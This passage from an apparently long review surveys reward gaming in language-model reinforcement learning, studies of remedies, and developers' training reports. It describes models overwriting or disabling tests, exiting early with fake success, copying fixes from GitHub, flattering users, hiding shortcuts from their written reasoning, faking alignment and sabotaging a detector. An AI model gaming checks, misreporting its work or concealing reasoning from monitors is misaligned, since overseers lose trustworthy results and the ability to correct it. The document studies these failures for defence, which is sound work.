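Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine. Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers kept out of training, confirmed that quality suffered with the weak grader. They peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316.

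The graders made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of roughly 53,000 cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. These proportions hardly changed during training. The policy apparently triggered more and more of the errors the grader had made from the start, so it may help to split compound criteria before training.

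Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for gaps in the rubrics by having the panel compare answers from before and after training. For the medical run with the strong grader, judge models given the rubric chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

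The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead. The share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria for correctness or omission fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

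This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not change the rubrics and train again. They also trained only once with each grader, and the judges without a rubric may have had their own biases. Model judges often favour long answers, but that bias would not explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones. A stronger grader roughly halved the loss in overall quality. In science, it came closest to eliminating the loss, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of the comparisons judged without a rubric.

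### Lenient and strict checkers

Automated verifiers have gaps of the same kind, and on some tasks researchers can calculate the exact effect of each gap. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. Because the policy was a program with 124,416 possible inputs, they could compute exactly which features had determined each decision.

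The true score balances precision (how many of the cited features mattered) against recall (how many of the features that mattered were cited). Suppose three features determined the decision. An explanation that cites only those three features scores 1. One that cites eight features, including those three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 3/8, so it scores 0.55. A lenient checker that tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give both explanations full marks.

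Before reinforcement learning, the true score on new policies was 0.731. The table shows the score after 150 steps with each checker, with two values where the researchers repeated the run:

| What the reward checked | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The exact score, but for a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| The exact score, but a language model read the explanation | 0.865 |
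| The exact score, with 5% of features misread at random | 0.821 |
| The exact score, with 15% misread at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The exact score, with 30% misread at random | 0.641 |
| Only whether the stated decision was right | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| How many of the relevant features the explanation cited | 0.692 |

With the two lenient checkers at the bottom, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The checker that tested only the decision soon accepted everything, and 137 of the 150 steps in its run provided no training signal. A checker with a missing rule did little harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking.

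Arunkumar and colleagues recommend making a checker too strict when it can't be exact. For the same amount of misranking, lenient checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones, with a plausible range from 1.7 to 7.3. But in the table, heavy random misreading lowered the score as much as padding did, even though it made the checker too strict on average. Each explanation involves ten features, so misreading 15% of features at random corrupts about 80% of the rewards. Even if random errors only slow learning, the delay matters when most rewards are wrong and training ends after 150 steps.

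The size of the loss was also hard to reproduce. The original runs with the checker for sufficient features finished about 0.22 below the exact reward on average. In ten runs with other software and settings, the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, and in three of them it was small enough to be due to chance.

Language-model agents have gamed a mixed checker in a similar way. Froger and colleagues used an early version of their smartphone checker as a reward. In search tasks, it examined only the agent's final message, so a language model judged whether the answer was right. Agents learned to fill the message with increasingly elaborate code-like text that contained no answer, and the judging model accepted it. Adding a general check on message style stopped this. The program's exact checks on contacts and IDs had not prevented the gaming because these tasks never used them. Froger and colleagues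 do not report how often this gaming happened.

Models don't always learn to exploit loopholes in real tests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete tests for short programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on better tests, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The outcome can be far worse when a model can overwrite the tests that grade it. In another study, a model tried this early in training, failed, and returned to honest solutions, but later found a way that worked. By the end, 99.9% of its outputs gamed the tests and 1.2% solved the problem.

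### Gaming copied from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model no score to game, but the model can learn to cheat by copying dishonest runs and then use what it learned once reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using number puzzles where a model can edit the test or the puzzle instead of solving it. Damani and colleagues later used the same puzzles to test VARL.

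OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 demonstrations, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those kept had gamed the tests, though nobody had asked o4-mini to do so. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. When the researchers first fine-tuned the other six on the demonstrations, two of them began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and ended up cheating in most attempts. A Llama model of similar size hardly ever cheated.

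A second experiment varied the share of gamed runs in sets of 2,000 demonstrations. When 5% of the runs were gamed, three small models took longer to start cheating than at 10% or 20%, and two of them also cheated less in the end. This makes the wrong fixes that Rajan found in coding demonstrations more worrying, though many of those fixes may be honest mistakes that don't teach a model to cheat.

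Demonstrations affected how models cheated as well as how often. A model that had imitated o4-mini cheated almost entirely by disabling the test, while one that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that appeared to be written just for those tests rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it.

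Removing the gamed demonstrations before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, more than with any other remedy. Instructions not to touch the tests reduced cheating but also made the model worse at solving puzzles, and the stricter version of the instructions reduced its success rate to zero.

Penalties for cheating worked better than instructions, and larger penalties worked faster. Suppose one of four attempts solves the puzzle, one cheats and two fail. If the penalty removes a quarter of the cheating attempt's reward, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0 and 0, and the cheating attempt is still 0.31 above the average. If the penalty removes three quarters, the cheating attempt gets 0.25, slightly below the average. But if no attempt solves the puzzle, GRPO's scaling cancels any partial penalty, as it can with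 VARL's small rewards, so only removing the cheating attempt's whole reward would help. Penalties also require detecting cheating, which was easy here because every cheat involved editing a file.

### Testing the remedies

Rubric gaming relies on fixed criteria. For example, a model that opens every answer with a tidy summary may satisfy "well organised" on every question, whatever the summary contains. Yang and colleagues therefore tried changing the criteria during training. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. All attempts at the same question are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. On average the advantages keep the same proportions, but they become noisier for answers that win because of a single criterion. The researchers suspect that this added noise is why the method helps, but have not shown it.

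They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
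| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak score would have given a much better model than continuing with dropout. Dropout also can't supply a criterion that the rubric's author left out.

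Stopping at the right time requires a signal other than the training reward, which was still rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no stronger grader. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question, rubric)]

The logarithms are averages per token. The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being prompted to. With the weak grader, the gap stopped improving partway through training. In all four main runs, it was at its best within 100 steps of the best score from the panel. The gap is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure whether answers are true, so the limits on detecting errors from the training record still apply. It also can't be used to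 detect that the rubric has the wrong criteria.

Making graders harder to fool helps against known tricks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that fine-tuned graders to reject the patterns policies had exploited. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the runs that had previously collapsed no longer did. But a new search found other patterns that the fine-tuned graders accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

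Occasional use of a reliable checker can help more, depending on the error. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact checker once every ten steps largely fixed the runs that had stalled, but the runs that had collapsed needed it every second step. Most models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted every attempt and gave no training signal, so almost all of the learning came from the exact checker. Moya and colleagues' audits of accepted responses also rely on occasional reliable checks.

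Developers can also look for flaws in a checker before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often each checker preferred the worse one. The checker that rewarded citing enough features did so 21% of the time, and the one that looked only at the decision did so 50% of the time, the same as chance. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure addresses whether the policy will encounter the flaw. If it will, repairs can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a similar process for agents, in which successful exploits guide repairs to the verifier and a further check confirms that honest solutions still pass.

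### When a cheap grader is enough

These results seem to conflict with those of Plesner and colleagues, who found that a grader costing $43 for a whole run trained models almost as well as their best grader. Part of the reason is that cheap graders vary widely in accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader was an open model, far cheaper than the panel, and a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family agreed with the panel on more than 90% of criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which graders with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. But accuracy is only a rough guide, because a policy can learn to repeat an error that was rare at first.

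The length of training probably matters too. Plesner and colleagues stopped after 100 steps. In the experiments with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, quality peaked at around step 200 or later and then declined. A grader that is good enough for 100 steps may therefore not be good enough for 500, though the comparison is rough because steps differ in size between studies.

Their final scores also would not have revealed one of the problems Mahmoud and colleagues found. Stronger models did the final grading, but they used rubrics, so an answer that satisfied the rubric by being less accurate or less concise could still score well. The very long answers in law and finance may be an example.

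A developer can keep the cheap grader for training and occasionally pay for a better check. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, having Claude Opus 4.6 grade 300 answers against their rubrics would cost about $40, so doing that every 25 steps would add about $160 to a 100-step run. Comparing some of the same answers without the rubric would help show what the rubric had left out.

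## What developers report from production training

A commercial model may have to fix code, prepare documents and hold a conversation, so its developers train it on several kinds of feedback. Xiaomi, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Microsoft AI have described how they combined these kinds of feedback in their 2026 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have described cases where feedback taught a model something unwanted.

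### Which feedback serves which task

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, gives the most detail. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) covers two models, the larger with about a trillion parameters. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, each model went through a single reinforcement learning run on a mixture of tasks:

| Task | Share of tasks | Feedback | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 68% | Automated tests, usually with a model grader that ranks the passing patches | Tests work at scale but score every passing patch the same |
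| Visual design | 13% | A rubric for basic quality, then comparisons between attempts | Good designs vary too much for fixed rules |
| General tool use | 12% | Rubrics, with a program judging exact items and a model judging the rest | Some requirements are exact and others are open-ended |
| Cybersecurity | 4% | A program that compares crash reports | A model grader's verdict on the same answer can change between runs |

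The remaining 3% covered "context following".

In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, the agent has to write an input that triggers a particular bug. Xiaomi checks the input by comparing the type of bug and the location of the crash with the original crash report. It doesn't test whether the input crashes the old version of the software but not the repaired one, because that test rejects good inputs if the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the versions can change the result. Xiaomi also writes the task description from the crash report, so the instructions match the check.

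DeepSeek also uses rules and tests where a program can check the answer. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rubrics instead of a reward model trained on preferences. The policy applies the rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to do the tasks and to grade them. DeepSeek says it chose this method because the grader can reason before it gives a score and because the method needs very few human labels. It calls the scores "highly robust" but gives no error rates with that description. Self-grading worked badly for Plesner and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter model finished far below its starting score, but that model was much smaller than DeepSeek's and had not been trained to grade.

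NVIDIA and Microsoft AI still use human preferences. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran reinforcement learning from human feedback after the stages with verifiable rewards, to improve instruction following, robustness and conversation quality. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says Microsoft AI uses preferences because they show directly whether better benchmark scores make the model better for its users.

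### How much to imitate before reinforcement learning

NVIDIA trains its recent models to imitate other companies' models. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Kimi K3 generated solutions in mathematics and science, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated mathematical proofs. For demonstrations of tool use on videos, NVIDIA kept only runs that ended normally, used the required tools successfully and matched a reference answer. When answers were too free-form for a program to compare, a model compared them. Because these demonstrations are selected with the same kinds of checks that are used for rewards, they can contain the same false positives.

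Microsoft AI chose not to train its model to imitate other companies' models. According to its paper *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), imitation is faster, but the resulting abilities lack the "steerability and robustness" needed for long reinforcement learning runs. The model's training included no examples of written reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

NVIDIA also warns that very long fine-tuning on demonstrations can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it started with a model that had already made three passes through the demonstrations, then compared two more passes with reinforcement learning using verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning matched or beat the extra passes in every field tested. Chu and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning could not repair a model after too much imitation.

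Xiaomi published a smaller experiment that shows what each stage added. It fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on runs by its own larger models, then used GRPO separately for each field:

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
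| AutomationBench (work across several apps) | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| Xiaomi's own coding test | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement on the first two tests, and imitation produced most of it on the last two. Xiaomi's coding test resembles its training tasks, which may explain the large jump after imitation. The figures don't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without the demonstrations, because it started from a model already trained on them.

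### One mixed run or several specialists

The companies disagree about whether to train on all tasks together. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), doing so was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than NVIDIA's earlier method of training on one kind of task at a time. NVIDIA still trained Nemotron 3 Super on software engineering separately, because those runs were slow and held up the rest. A few months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a single training stage that covered everything from software engineering to chat and safety.

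DeepSeek, by contrast, replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model with on-policy distillation. It trained a separate specialist for each field, first with fine-tuning and then with GRPO, and distilled more than ten of them into one student model. DeepSeek says that mixed training often damages some abilities and that distillation avoids this in practice. Its distillation compares the specialist's and student's probabilities for every possible next token. Scoring only the token the student chose takes less computation, but those scores were noisy and often made training unstable.

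The two claims can both be true. NVIDIA compared mixed training with sequential training, and DeepSeek compared distillation with mixed training, so distillation might beat both mixed and sequential training. Recent recipes combine the approaches. Nemotron 3.5 Super's training starts with fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, training of expert teachers, and distillation. Microsoft AI trained three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then consolidated them into one model. In January, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) described adding the teachers' token scores to the advantages from outcome rewards. The student matched or beat the best teacher in most fields.

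For MiMo-V2.6, distillation came after the mixed run and added tasks for which Xiaomi had no reliable reward, such as scientific research and developing long games. For these tasks, Xiaomi trained a teacher on synthetic demonstrations. The student then started partway through a demonstration and wrote only the next turn, in its own words, and the teacher scored each token of that turn. Limiting the student to one turn keeps its mistakes from compounding, but also gives it less practice at recovering from them.

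### Ranking the patches that pass

Xiaomi uses model graders to get more information out of its coding tests. For some tasks that the agent usually solves, a model first studies several attempts and writes a rubric for the solution and another for the agent's way of working. The reward is then

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

A patch that fails the tests receives a reward of zero. A passing patch receives the product of its two scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a reward of 0.72. Because passing patches can receive different rewards, a group in which every attempt passes can still provide a training signal.

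For the other coding tasks, a grader compares all the attempts in a group and can run further tests. It ranks the passing patches by criteria such as how well they avoid unnecessary changes, and gives each one a quality factor f between 0 and 1. If it confirms cheating in a run, it sets that run's reward to zero.

Take the four attempts at the date bug. Runs 1 and 2 fixed it, run 3 failed, and run 4 rewrote the tests. If the grader catches run 4, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages before any scaling are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Suppose run 1 gets a quality factor of 1 and run 2, which added no test, gets 0.6. Multiplying by these factors gives 0.5 and 0.3. Xiaomi then scales both up so that they again add up to 1:

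λ = (0.5 + 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.25

The final advantages are 0.625 for run 1 and 0.375 for run 2, while the failures keep −0.5 each. Without the scaling, penalties would outweigh rewards in the update, which Xiaomi says can make the model's outputs increasingly random. (It caps the scaling factor in practice.)

Xiaomi tested this ranking by training the smaller model on coding with and without it. Without ranking, the agent took more and more turns, and more runs hit the length limit, which made it hard for the agent to keep improving. With ranking, the pass rate was still rising at step 52. Audits also found that the agent trained without ranking increasingly hid errors, loosened checks on input and added code for situations that might never arise, all of which can help a patch pass. The grader both ranks patches and detects cheating, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped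 more.

Under a separate rule, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist or writes a call in the wrong format, the tokens in that turn get no credit when the run passes and an extra penalty when it fails. The rule would not apply to the faulty edit at turn 3 of the date example, because the tool call itself was valid.

All this grading cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model. Generating the attempts and updating the model each took about 44%.

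### Fixes copied from the internet

In early experiments, Xiaomi's agents found ways to pass the tests without working out the repair. One agent, asked to correct a misleading error message in the astronomy library Astropy, downloaded the current version of the file from GitHub, where the developers had already fixed it. Others installed a newer release and copied from that. This worked because the automated tests used as feedback checked only the final patch and could not detect where it came from.

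*MiMo-V2.6* describes several defences against cheating. Xiaomi removed later versions from the repositories' histories, deleted files that could reveal the answer and cut off network access. It then used another agent to look for remaining leaks, fixed them and repeated the search until the agent found none. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of trajectories, not counting any that the auditors missed.

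### Ratings that favoured flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are a form of preference feedback, but each judges a single reply without comparing it to another, and comes from the person the reply may have flattered. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

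For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.5 lower on users' ratings. If the ratings are added to the main reward with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply still leads by 0.05. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply leads by 0.05. A useful signal can therefore do harm if it is given too much weight.

OpenAI's pre-release checks failed for a related reason. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The checks included no specific test for flattery, and OpenAI released the model because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

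The thumbs ratings were probably one of several causes. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. OpenAI suspected that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but did harm together.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning in one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

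This was process feedback that judged the model's written plans as well as its actions. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training rewards both equally. The second response leaves the developer worse off, because written reasoning is one of the main places to look for cheating. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

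Developers can still use agents' written reasoning to investigate cheating. Xiaomi's auditors read it to learn how agents had obtained their fixes, and one agent had written that it would look at the file on GitHub. But Xiaomi also gives confirmed cheats zero reward, and if the evidence comes from the reasoning, an agent might learn to write less about its plans. Using evidence from commands and downloaded files reduces that risk.

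### From gaming tests to siding with the grader

Gaming one set of tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on tests, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew to be exploitable. One trick was to end the test program early with an exit code that signals success. This earned full reward because the automated verifier checked only the reported result.

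The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also behaved badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward gaming, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

Training on human preferences only partly fixed the misbehavior. When the feedback judged replies to ordinary chat prompts, the model learned to behave well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent on longer tasks with tools. Safety training on more varied tasks worked better, as did preventing the cheating in the first place.

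Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated in nearly every attempt, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to see itself as dishonest in general, and that permission prevents this. Developers who want working code still have to repair the broken tests.

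The researchers chose vulnerable environments and supplied the knowledge of how to exploit them, so these results show what can follow from gaming but don't measure how often it does.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, worked with OpenAI to study whether reinforcement learning trains a model to seek its grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues published the results in July 2026 as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behaviour it chose. Later versions chose the behaviour the grader would reward more often than earlier ones did.

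Fixing a test stops a model from exploiting that flaw, but a model that acts to get its grader's approval may look for another. The study followed a whole reinforcement learning run, so its results don't separate the effects of tests, rubrics and preferences, or of judging single actions and judging complete attempts at a task. They also don't show how strong the tendency to seek approval would be after safety training.

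### Gaps in the developers' accounts

Developers seldom change one signal at a time. During reinforcement learning, the larger MiMo-V2.6 model's score on the DeepSWE coding tasks rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The training combined tests, rubrics, rankings and penalties, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each. Xiaomi's experiment with ranking and NVIDIA's comparison of verifiable rewards with further imitation are exceptions. For most other choices, the companies give a reason but no experiment that an outsider could check.

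*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that outside reviewers often can't audit the reward function. The survey says they would need to confirm both that the reward reflects what the agent actually did and that the evidence behind the reward is sound. For example, a search agent might truthfully record that it found a fact, yet earn a reward because the stored pages used to check the fact are out of date.

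Xiaomi has published a log of its training run, along with about 7,000 tasks and their verifiers. Outsiders can check those tasks for false positives, but they can't measure the errors in the tasks and grading data that Xiaomi did not release.

Companies also decide which failures to describe. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had noticed the flattery, but the public might never have learned of Google's accident if Google had not reported it. The number of published incidents is therefore weak evidence of which kind of feedback fails most often, and a company that reports several may simply be more open than one that reports none.
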